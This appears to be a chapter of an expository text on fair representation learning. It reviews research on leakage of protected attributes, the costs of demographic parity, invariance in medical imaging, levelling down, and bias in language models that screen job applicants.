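Information theory suggests why removal is so difficult. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, consider deterministic networks, which always turn the same input into the same representation. Each layer of such a network calculates weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through an activation function. Two common activation functions, tanh and the sigmoid, are one-to-one, meaning that different sums always give different results. If every layer is one-to-one, no two different files share a representation. In principle, one could work back from the representation to the file, so

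information about group in the representation = information about group in the file

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between files and groups is the uncertainty about a file minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the person's group. A one-to-one network gives every distinct file a new, unique label, which changes neither quantity, so the mutual information stays the same.

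A layer with a one-to-one activation function can still give different people the same representation. For example, if all the weights on an input are exactly zero, people who differ only in that input get the same representation. But training rarely produces exact zeros, and a network that only shrinks an input's influence keeps the information.

Some networks escape the theorem:

- ReLU, another common activation function, replaces every negative sum with zero, so different files can end up with the same representation.
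- Rounding merges nearby values. Every computer rounds to some extent, and a designer can go further by allowing only a few values.
- Added randomness can give people from different groups the same representation by chance.

ReLU has a practical drawback when the inputs take only a limited number of values. The representation's information about group membership then changes in jumps as the weights change. Most small adjustments leave it the same, so training has no gradient to follow. Fair normalizing flows avoid the theorem in another way, by giving each group its own encoder. Two people with different files can then get the same representation if they belong to different groups.

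An encoder's output may contain information about group membership that is hard to extract. Suppose an encoder reduces each applicant's file to a single number whose sixth decimal digit is odd for group A and even for group B. The number reveals each applicant's group, but a classifier suited to broad patterns would probably not detect it. We therefore cannot use the theorem to predict whether a leakage test will find anything in practice.

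### Eight methods on six datasets

Cerrato and colleagues tested whether eight methods really remove the protected attribute, using Adult, COMPAS, the German credit data, a bank's marketing records, and census records from Alaska and Hawaii. They randomly divided each dataset into training and test data 15 times. For each division and method, they tried 100 combinations of settings, then retrained the method using the best combination with 11 weights on invariance, from none to the maximum. They gave the resulting representations to an automated machine-learning program, which searched for the classifier that best predicted the protected attribute. They trained about 225,000 models, and the program trained about 110,000 more.

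The last column shows whether the program's predictions fell to about chance level when the weight on invariance was high.

| Method | Rounding or randomness in the representation | Attribute hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Each number is a random 0 or 1 | Yes |
| DetBinaryMI | Rounding, without the random draws | Yes |
| Variational fair autoencoder | Random draws | Yes |
| ICVAE, another variational autoencoder | Random draws | Yes |
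| Adversarial training | None | No |
| Normalizing flows with one encoder for everyone | None | No |
| Deep domain confusion, which matches the groups' distributions | None | No |
| Zemel and colleagues' clusters | None in the software used | No |

For the last four methods, the program scored well above chance at many or all weights. A version of adversarial training with ReLU did not consistently remove the attribute either, although the theorem does not apply to it.

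The pattern fits the theorem. The two binary methods are the clearest comparison, since DetBinaryMI hid the attribute with rounding alone. The other methods differ in many ways besides randomness, so the experiment cannot show that randomness explains their results. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its accuracy when invariance was given no weight, and other settings might have removed more of the attribute. Hiding the attribute also seems to have reduced accuracy on the main task, since the deterministic methods were generally more accurate.

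A developer who looked only at decisions would have missed the leakage. On most datasets, all eight methods achieved a similar balance between accuracy and demographic parity. On COMPAS, adversarial training achieved the best balance, yet its representations still revealed race. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final layer may explain this result. When outcomes are related to group membership, a model that predicts outcomes badly will tend to treat the groups more alike.

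### Fair on one task and unfair on another

Leakage that is harmless in one task can cause harm in another. Developers often justify fair representations by describing a company where one trusted team prepares the data and other teams use it for purposes nobody has foreseen. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that most studies test representations only on the task used to train them. A representation could pass such a test even if it contained only the predicted yes-or-no answer to that task.

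The TransFair benchmark uses two datasets, each with a training task and four extra tasks. The first has census records of 183,896 working Californians. Its protected attribute is sex, and its training task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. The second has 218,415 records of hospital stays. Its protected attribute is being over 60, and its training task is to predict whether a patient has any of the serious conditions counted by the Charlson index. The extra tasks range from closely related to the training task to almost unrelated.

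The researchers trained representations with five methods, then trained ordinary classifiers on those representations for every task. All five methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks and worse on the others. On some weakly related tasks in the hospital data, classifiers trained on the representations meant to be fair had larger parity gaps than a model trained on the raw records without regard to fairness.

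A small leak can produce this result if the representation has lost the information that the new task needs. Suppose a condition affects 55% of older patients and 45% of younger ones, and the two groups are the same size. A perfect model would have a parity gap of 10 points. Now suppose the only information the representation holds about the condition is a faint trace of age, enough to classify 60% of each group correctly as older or younger. Of the patients classified as older, 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 45% = 51% have the condition, so the most accurate rule predicts it for all of them and nobody else. This rule gives a positive prediction to 60% of older patients and 40% of younger ones, a gap of 20 points.

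When the researchers trained one method, FARE, directly on each extra task, it balanced accuracy and parity reasonably well, so the tasks were not simply too hard. Training FARE to preserve the original records, rather than for a particular task, improved its results on weakly related tasks but worsened them on closely related ones. The same change was not enough for two other methods on some tasks.

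Madras and colleagues had more encouraging results with the same hospital data: their representations narrowed the average gap in error rates across ten new tasks. However, they used a different method and measured fairness differently from Pouget and colleagues, who report parity gaps. TransFair covers only two datasets and one type of final classifier, so it cannot show how often fairness carries over, but it does show that developers cannot assume fairness will carry over.

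### Recovering an attribute and relying on it

A representation can reveal a protected attribute even if the model's decisions don't depend on it. Suppose a bank's model represents each applicant with two numbers, one that predicts repayment and one that records the applicant's group. A new classifier trained on this representation could identify every applicant's group. But if the final layer of the bank's model gives the second number a weight of zero, the bank's decisions don't use it.

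If no classifier could recover the attribute from the representation, decisions based on the representation alone would occur at the same rate in every group. But recovering the attribute does not show that the model treats anyone unfairly. Parikh and colleagues note that a representation containing only task-relevant features can still reveal group if those features are more common in one group.

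*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, by Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, shows how far the two can diverge in a benchmark of about 3,000 models. The researchers trained models to tell even digits from odd ones, with a blue background behind 10% of the even digits and 90% of the odd ones. The background colour stood in for the protected attribute. They also trained models to predict income in the Adult data, where people under 30 made up 6% of high earners and 36% of low earners. They balanced the test sets so that guessing the attribute would be right half the time.

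| Method | Digits: parity gap | Digits: colour recovered | Adult: parity gap | Adult: age group recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35 points | 96% | 22 points | 65% |
| Adversarial training for parity | 15 | 100% | 17 | 55% |
| A separate adversary for each outcome | 35 | 100% | 2 | 54% |
| Splitting the representation into sensitive and other parts | 55 | 100% | 19 | 98% |

On the digits, adversarial training more than halved the parity gap, but the colour could still be recovered perfectly. On Adult, using a separate adversary for each outcome nearly eliminated both the gap and the leakage. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the methods reduce bias mainly by balancing the groups during training instead of removing the attribute. The figures should be read cautiously because the researchers reported each measure at its best setting, so two numbers in the same row may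 come from different models.

What to test depends on who will use the representation. A hospital that publishes representations of its patients cannot control what others train on them, so it needs evidence that several kinds of classifier fail to recover the attribute when tested on new patients. A bank that uses one model for one decision can measure that model's approval and error rates for each group, and some leakage of the attribute may be harmless. Cerrato and colleagues doubt that such a bank needs a fair representation, because simpler methods are easier to explain and adjusting a finished model's cut-offs is provably optimal if the bank is allowed to use the applicant's group when deciding.

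If the bank later trains a new final layer on the old representation, doing so can bring back much of the gap between groups, as happened in the LEACE experiment on biographies.

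## When invariance makes decisions better and when it makes them worse

A model whose decisions are independent of a protected attribute can still serve people worse than the model it replaces. If the groups' base rates differ, such a model must make some errors.

### The least error that demographic parity allows

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for any model that satisfies demographic parity,

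error in group A + error in group B ≥ gap in base rates

Suppose that 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay a loan, and that a lender approves 35% of each. Even if the lender knows exactly who would repay, it has to refuse good borrowers who make up 15% of group A and approve bad borrowers who make up 15% of group B. The two error rates sum to 30 percentage points, which is the gap between the groups' repayment rates. Any other shared approval rate between 20% and 50% gives the same minimum total, and a rate outside that range gives a higher one.

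The proof uses the fact that each mistake adds at most one person to the difference between the number of people approved in a group and the number who qualify. The gap between a group's approval rate and its base rate therefore can't exceed its error rate. If two groups have base rates 30 points apart and equal approval rates, their error rates must add up to at least 30 points.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 15% or more, even if the average is much lower. For example, if group B makes up 5% of applicants and the lender approves half of all applicants, group B's error rate may be the full 30% while the average is only 1.5%.

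Partial parity lowers the minimum total error by the remaining gap in approval rates. A lender that tolerates a gap of 10 points faces a minimum of 20 points instead of 30. A model that errs on 20% of each group already has a total error of 40 points, which is above the minimum for full parity, so its developer can't use the theorem to predict how much accuracy would fall under parity.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (*FAIRSPLIT*, 2026) measured that loss in an experiment that varied only the gap in base rates. The task was to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling, with sex as the protected attribute. Their method, FairSplit, divides the representation into a part that the model uses for prediction and a part that absorbs information about sex. The last column shows the loss in average precision, which measures how well a model ranks smiling faces above the others. A perfect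 model scores 100.

| Gap in base rates | Parity gap, standard training | Parity gap, FairSplit | Loss in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

The last reductions in the parity gap can add the most error. When Zhao and Gordon applied adversarial training to the Adult income data, a moderate weight on the adversary cut the gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points and raised the overall error from 15.7% to 16.6%. A weight ten times as large cut the gap only to 2.8 points and raised the error to 20.1%.

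The theorem does not restrict equalised odds, which a perfect prediction satisfies. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that the same is true of accuracy parity, which means equal error rates across groups. Zhao and Gordon proved that invariance can bring error rates closer together if the data contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for each group. The Adult data seem not to meet these conditions, since the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 points.

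### When the cost is worth paying

In the theorem, an error is a mismatch between a prediction and the recorded outcome. Suppose half of each group would in fact repay, but a bank branch wrongly recorded 30 of every 100 people in group B as defaulters. The recorded base rates of repayment are then 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A model that identified every good borrower would satisfy demographic parity. Its error rate in group B would appear to be 30%, the minimum the theorem sets, even though nobody received a worse decision.

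Cases are harder to judge when the records are right but the difference they show results from an injustice, such as a long exclusion from steady jobs. A lender that insists on parity will then make real errors, refusing some people who would have repaid or approving some who will default, and a default can hurt the borrower too. Parity may still be reasonable when the decision provides an opportunity that could reduce the original disadvantage, such as a place on a training course. It is hard to defend in diagnosis, because reporting a disease equally often in two groups that have it at different rates means misdiagnosing some patients.

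### Why invariance can't improve prediction on familiar data

Jones and colleagues proved a theorem that covers other kinds of bias as well as unequal base rates. In their skin-lesion example, data are unbiased if skin colour, which reflects the group, adds nothing to what the lesion reveals about the label. The argument has five steps:

1. A representation that is independent of group can't use skin colour, so it can use only the lesion.
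2. Standard training, given enough data, uses whatever helps to predict the label and ignores the rest. It therefore uses skin colour only if the training data are biased.
3. So invariance removes something only if the training data are biased. Otherwise, standard training would have ignored skin colour anyway.
4. Invariance costs nothing only if skin colour doesn't help to predict the labels in the test data, which means that the test data are unbiased.
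5. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, they are either both biased or both unbiased. Invariance then either removes nothing or loses information that would have improved the predictions.

The second step can fail when data are scarce, because a model may rely on a chance correlation with skin colour. Invariance could then help by preventing the model from using that correlation, although Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large models trained on large datasets.

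A model that uses only the lesion may still not be invariant. If malignant lesions are more common in one group, demographic parity also requires the model to discard some diagnostic information.

Loss in the theorem is measured against the test labels, so the theorem doesn't show that invariance makes decisions worse when those labels are wrong. Most researchers test invariance on a random sample held back from the training data, and the theorem implies that a developer can't expect it to raise accuracy there. Invariance can improve accuracy only under distribution shift, when the model will be used in a setting that lacks the bias in its training data.

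### Training on damaged medical images

Jones and colleagues compared standard training with an adversarial method in 660 training runs on two chest X-ray datasets, two skin datasets and one set of retinal photographs, covering eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. When the training and test data came from the same undamaged dataset, the adversarial method was never clearly more accurate for either group in any combination, and it was sometimes less accurate.

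They then damaged the training data for one group in three ways and tested the models on undamaged data.

| Bias | Damage to one group's training data | Effect of invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Blurred half of the images that showed disease | Helped the damaged group if the model could easily recognise group from the images |
| Prevalence | Deleted half of the patients with disease | Little benefit |
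| Annotation | Relabelled half of the patients with disease as healthy | Little benefit |

For all three kinds of damage, the effect of invariance depended on how easily a model could recognise the groups. When the groups were hard to recognise, invariance made results substantially worse for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that weak signs of group membership are entangled with signs of disease, so removing the first also degrades the second. A second method, which hides group membership only among people with the same outcome, gave the same pattern.

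These conditions are demanding, and a developer can easily check only one of them, by training a classifier to recognise the groups. To find out which kind of bias the records contain, the developer needs outside knowledge. The experiments also treat the original datasets as unbiased, which they probably aren't, and the artificial damage they introduce is simpler than real bias. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic test would be awkward, since a researcher with an unbiased dataset could simply train on it.

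### Demographic shortcuts and new hospitals

Moving a model to another hospital is a natural case of distribution shift. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using four diagnostic tasks and six training methods. They compared how often each model wrongly classified sick patients as healthy in different groups. With standard training, the gap in this error rate between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 percentage points.

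The researchers then measured how well a new classifier could predict each patient's age, race or sex from the models' representations. Models for which the classifier did better tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases they report. This suggests, but does not prove, that the models used demographic traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis.

On new patients from the same Boston data, both group-robust and adversarial training could close a 20-point gap between age groups in the rate of missed enlarged hearts while keeping a similar AUC. This is consistent with the theorem of Jones and colleagues, which rules out better prediction but not a smaller gap. But when the task was to identify healthy patients, models with smaller gaps in error rates had lower average precision, and the reliability of their predicted probabilities differed more between groups.

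Yang and colleagues next applied the Boston models to five datasets from other parts of the United States and from Spain and Vietnam. Models that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the new sites. In another 3, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps at the new sites was positive but weak.

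For example, a model trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick men and women there as healthy at almost the same rate. When the model was moved to Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 points for men. Testing the model only at Stanford would not have revealed this gap.

The researchers then compared ways to choose a model before using it at a new site, considering only models whose AUC was close to that of the best standard model. Choosing the model that revealed least about the protected attribute led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, adversarial training had the smallest average gaps across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute.

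That is good evidence for invariance where the theory allows for it. But the 42 combinations reuse the same five datasets, so they provide much weaker evidence than 42 separate hospitals would. A smaller gap also doesn't show that any group received better diagnoses.

The problem persists in newer models. A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined a model that can diagnose many conditions from chest X-rays without separate training for each. Across five datasets, the model showed larger gaps between groups than board-certified radiologists did, and it missed disease more often in some groups, including Black women. Its representations also contained more demographic information than radiologists could extract from the images.

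### Comparisons with standard training

The largest comparison is less favourable to invariance. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets, using standard training and ten alternatives, three of which train a representation to hide the protected attribute. No alternative did significantly better than standard training on overall AUC, the AUC of the worst group or the gap between groups, whether the test data came from the same source as the training data or a new one.

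The result makes large, dependable gains unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because some of the datasets have only a few hundred scans and the tests on new sources used just two pairs of datasets. SWAD, the method that ranked highest for overall and worst-group AUC, makes networks more robust in general and doesn't take groups into account. Choosing among standard models by their worst group's AUC, instead of their overall AUC, significantly improved results for that group without significantly reducing overall performance.

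An average over many datasets can hide cases where a method works. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues, 2023) compared robust and invariant training on two skin datasets. In the first, 52% of lesions without a bandage were malignant, compared with 2% of those with one, so a model could use the bandage as a shortcut. In the second, the mix of diagnoses varied with skin type.

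| Method | Bandages: worst-group accuracy | Skin types: worst-group AUC | Skin types: AUC for cancer on the darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.6% | 0.617 | 0.810 |
| Fixed weights for small groups | 59.3% | 0.673 | 0.853 |
| Adversarial training | 73.0% | 0.607 | 0.758 |
| Group-robust training | 76.0% | 0.640 | 0.848 |
| Group-robust training that favours small groups | 78.6% | 0.647 | 0.877 |
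| Group-robust and adversarial training, then retraining the last layer | 80.0% | 0.680 | 0.837 |

Adversarial training greatly improved results for the worst-performing group in the bandage data, but the researchers also sampled the smallest group more often, which may explain part of the gain. In the skin-type data, adversarial training made the model worse at detecting cancer on the darkest skin, where missed cancers were the main concern.

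The contrast fits the finding that invariance works better when groups are easy to recognise, as bandages are. It fits less well with the finding that invariance hardly helps when prevalence differs, because prevalence differed between lesions with and without a bandage. But that difference was far more extreme than the one Jones and colleagues created, and standard training may have relied on it much more heavily.

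Kumar and colleagues found that their adversarial training did not hide the bandages. They suggest that the part of the network that predicts the diagnosis relied on the shortcut and outweighed the adversary's effect. Group-robust training weakens that reliance, which may be why the combination did best on the worst-performing groups. The combination's lead in the skin-type data is small compared with the variation between runs.

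Shkabrii and colleagues tested methods for predicting whether annotators had labelled a celebrity as attractive when one sex made up only 5% of the training data. The share labelled attractive was 40 percentage points higher for one sex than for the other. One rival method penalises HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the predictions and sex, whereas FairSplit applies HSIC to the representation.

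| Method | Parity gap, original data | Parity gap, one sex 5% of training data | Average precision, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.8 points | 54.0 points | 84.5 |
| Adversarial training | 45.9 | 52.3 | 84.9 |
| HSIC penalty on predictions | 23.9 | 19.4 | 81.3 |
| FairSplit | 18.3 | 18.2 | 80.4 |

On the imbalanced data, adversarial training barely reduced the gap, while the other two methods cut it by almost two-thirds. But adversarial training was already weak on the original data, and the researchers did not retune any method for the imbalance. Adversarial training did better on the Adult data, where it cut the gap from 19.4 to 6.1 points. The test is therefore a reason to distrust untuned adversarial training when a group is small, but not to reject the method in general. Attractiveness is also subjective, so it is unclear how much losing accuracy on this task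 matters.

On the Adult dataset, seven rival methods, including adversarial training, narrowed the parity gap to between 0.7 and 6.1 points, but all seven widened the gap in true positive rates, from 9.3 points with standard training to between 21.8 and 34.2 points. A developer who checked only approval rates would have missed the wider gap in true positive rates. With FairSplit, that gap was 8.2 points. The researchers had chosen each method's settings for parity, so better settings for equal opportunity may exist.

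### Levelling down

The gap between groups can also shrink because results get worse for the group that was doing better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common practice encourages this levelling down. Most fairness criteria require groups to be equal but don't specify at what level. Developers then choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and that model often levels down.

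Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups have a tumour, and that a model finds 90 of the tumours in group A and 70 in group B. The model could reach equality by finding 90 in group B too, but it would raise 300 more false alarms. Or it could miss 20 more tumours in group A. The first change adds a net 280 errors and the second adds 20, so a search for the most accurate model that meets the equality requirement selects the second, which helps nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues name two exceptions: the search may fail to find the most accurate model, or the model may not be flexible enough to treat the groups differently.

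With large neural networks, the outcome can be even worse. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested existing fairness methods on CelebA. On average across 13 labels, such as whether someone wears glasses, the methods narrowed the gaps between men and women but lowered accuracy for both, including the sex that had been worse off.

The explanation splits error into noise, bias and variance. A large network fits its training photographs almost perfectly, so a penalty has hardly any gap between groups to correct in the training data. The gap on new photographs comes mainly from variance. Equal true positive rates are also easy to achieve with a bad model. A model that guesses at random has the same true positive rate for every group, so a method can appear to succeed just by adding noise.

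Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by how well it performs on its worst-off group and collecting more data for that group. They tested generated images as the closest substitute for new data. With 10,000 real training photographs, adding generated images raised accuracy for the worse-off sex from 85.7% to 85.9% and also raised overall accuracy slightly, but the gap in true positive rates, the usual measure of bias, widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points.

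One reply is that levelling down isn't inevitable, since Yang and colleagues closed gaps at the original site with little loss in AUC, even for the worst-performing group. They accept, though, that enforcing equal error rates often lowers performance. Another reply is that Zietlow and colleagues' analysis covers only criteria that a perfect model would satisfy, so it does not extend to demographic parity.

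Zong and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on what the model is used to allocate. If a hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds, a bed denied to one patient goes to another, so a worse result for one group can mean a better one for another. Equality between groups is then a sensible aim. A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from other patients, so for diagnosis they favour the model that gives the best results for the group it serves worst. By that standard, SWAD can be an improvement even where it widens the gap between groups, because it consistently improved results for every group.

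## Language models that assess applicants

Each model described so far learned one task from examples of that task. An employer can now skip this step by giving a general language model, of the kind behind chatbots, a CV and a job description and asking whether to interview the candidate. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose AI screening software nearly every Fortune 500 company uses, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

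Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, also called alignment, it learns from a much smaller set of chosen examples to follow instructions and respect social norms. Neither stage normally uses the employer's own hiring decisions. This differs from the 2018 Amazon case described in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), where a model built to rank CVs learned to mark down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". An employer that uses a general model has no table of past hires to rebalance, and the pre-training text is too large and too poorly labelled to sample by group. Many details in a CV can also hint at race or sex, including the name, college, clubs and choice of adjectives.

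### Identical CVs with different names

Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao and colleagues did the same with 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real US job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and sex. One name in each pair was distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out, so

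gap = (pairs with only the White candidate accepted − pairs with only the Black candidate accepted) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5, released in 2023, the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. A large field experiment on human employers found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, although only one model represents the older generation.

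Other studies varied different details about the applicants. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status outright and had models choose between two candidates. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, varied names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, and asked models for salary estimates. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and emergency care, and tested models current in 2026.

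| Study | Models | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | 24,024 pairs per model for race, 48,048 for sex | The 2023 model favoured White and male names; later ones mostly favoured Black and female names |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | 29 | 70,800 choices per model | After post-training, women chosen 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, disabled candidates 6% less often than others |
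| Keita and colleagues | 5 | 2,484 CVs in 12 versions each | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | 40,726 requests | No gap remained significant after correction for multiple tests |

An advantage of 13% means that a model choosing between a man and a woman with the same qualifications would pick the woman about 53 times in 100. Human employers treat disabled applicants much worse than the models did. In the field experiments that Wang, Shen and Thaler use for comparison, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses.

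The results can differ and all be correct. Keita and colleagues gave the male version of every CV words such as "decisive" and the female version words such as "empathetic". When they used the same words for both sexes in 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Changing the descriptive words raised the estimate in every case, so the wording caused part of the original gap.

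The wording of the job advertisement can also affect applicants' scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models and found that advertisements with words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, while phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about twice the largest demographic effect, though the data were too noisy to establish that the order effect was larger. When asked the purpose of a set of identical applications under different names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, so their answers may not show how they would treat real applicants. An employer can't assume that a published result, in either direction, applies to its own model and prompt.

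### CVs without names

Many employers remove names before screening, which is a form of fairness through unawareness. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether this works for 18 language models in Singapore. They wrote one CV without a name for each of 100 jobs, then made 40 versions of each CV by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, without changing the qualifications.

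The models identified ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. For one model, the F1 score for ethnicity, which is 1 when every guess is right, was 0.97 with all the details and 0.13 with none. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, but identifying sex required combining several weaker proxies, as in the postcode example. With languages only, the score for sex was 0.47, no better than with no details. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

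The details also affected the models' choices. When a model compared each version with the plain CV, it chose the best-treated group's version about 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated group's, on average. Chinese men usually ranked highest, and Malay or Indian women usually ranked near the bottom. These gaps favoured the majority, unlike most of the gaps in the American tests of names.

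Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the size of the gap shows how sensitive the models are to obvious hints, not how often they discriminate in practice. Some details may also be relevant to a job, since membership of a robotics club suggests technical interest. But when a further test of four models varied only the stated language, the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often.

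Deleting hobbies and languages as well would still leave the applicant's own writing. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes written language as a rich source of clues to an applicant's sex, and the experiment with "decisive" and "empathetic" shows that models respond to such wording.

A college can also reveal race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymous CVs saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Four models recommended interviews 2.3 to 7.6 percentage points more often for applicants from the historically Black colleges. Colleges differ in more than race, but an edit aimed at race, described below, removed most of the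 gap.

### Gaps that return with a realistic prompt

Earlier studies had found that simply telling a model not to discriminate removed most racial and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this using just over a hundred real CVs from information technology workers, to which they added names and pronouns. They tried four instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a stronger warning about legal consequences
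- an instruction to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement about fairness in hiring

The racial gap, averaged over the four instructions, was at most about 2 points in each of four open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and change.

The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap rose to between 2 and 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. The cause is unclear. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference in the three commercial models tested.

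No instruction was reliably best. In Mistral Small, the warning about legal consequences left a gap of 4 points, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13 to 15. In Gemma-3 12B, the same warning left a gap of 10 points, and the instruction to check for hidden assumptions left a smaller gap of 7.

The commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average gaps of 7 to 9 points. Asking for a brief explanation before the answer reduced the gaps to between 0 and 4 points (with an older version of Claude), but they rose to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex, so an employer who read them would not have noticed the bias.

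### Editing race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried a form of invariance that needs no retraining. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, the lists of numbers that make up its representation. Their edit, which is closely related to linear erasure, works as follows:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about Black and White people, and average each layer's activations for each group.
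2. Take the difference between the two averages as the "race direction", after adjusting for how much each number usually varies.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along this direction.
4. While the model processes a real CV, move every activation to the midpoint along this direction and leave everything else unchanged.

In symbols,

new activation = activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

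If the White average is at 3 and the Black average is at −1, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves an activation at 2.5 down by 1.5 to that midpoint. The researchers made the same edit for sex. The table shows the average racial gap, where a plus sign means the model favoured Black candidates. It also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Gap, short prompt | Gap, Meta's description | Gap, same prompt after editing | MMLU before and after |
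|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 points | +2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7%, 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | 73.2%, 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9%, 79.8% |

The edit also reduced the gaps between colleges to about 2 points or less. This is encouraging because the researchers found the directions using invented scenarios unrelated to those colleges. The edit did little harm to the models' other abilities, except in Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

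Some failures do not show in the averages across the four instructions. When told to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it. The 5.4-point gap is a difference of only 12 recommendations among 222 CVs for each sex, so it may be partly chance. The results for each instruction still matter, because an employer would use only one.

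Editing also changed how many people the models recommended. Gemma-3 12B recommended 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Mistral Small recommended 34% of White and 46% of Black candidates before, and 33% of both afterwards, so the gap closed almost entirely because it recommended fewer Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't explain why Gemma-3 12B recommended more candidates of both races. The paired test also can't show whether either model chose better candidates after the edit, because nobody knows how well these applicants would have done the job.

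Later work supports the finding of hidden gaps more strongly than the remedy. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to test seven models on the same CVs. It found gaps in favour of women in five models and in favour of Black candidates in five. These gaps were usually 3 to 5 points, and the models' explanations seldom mentioned them. The study did not test the edit. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan in which editing race out of two smaller models roughly halved the bias but carried over poorly to prompts with a different format.

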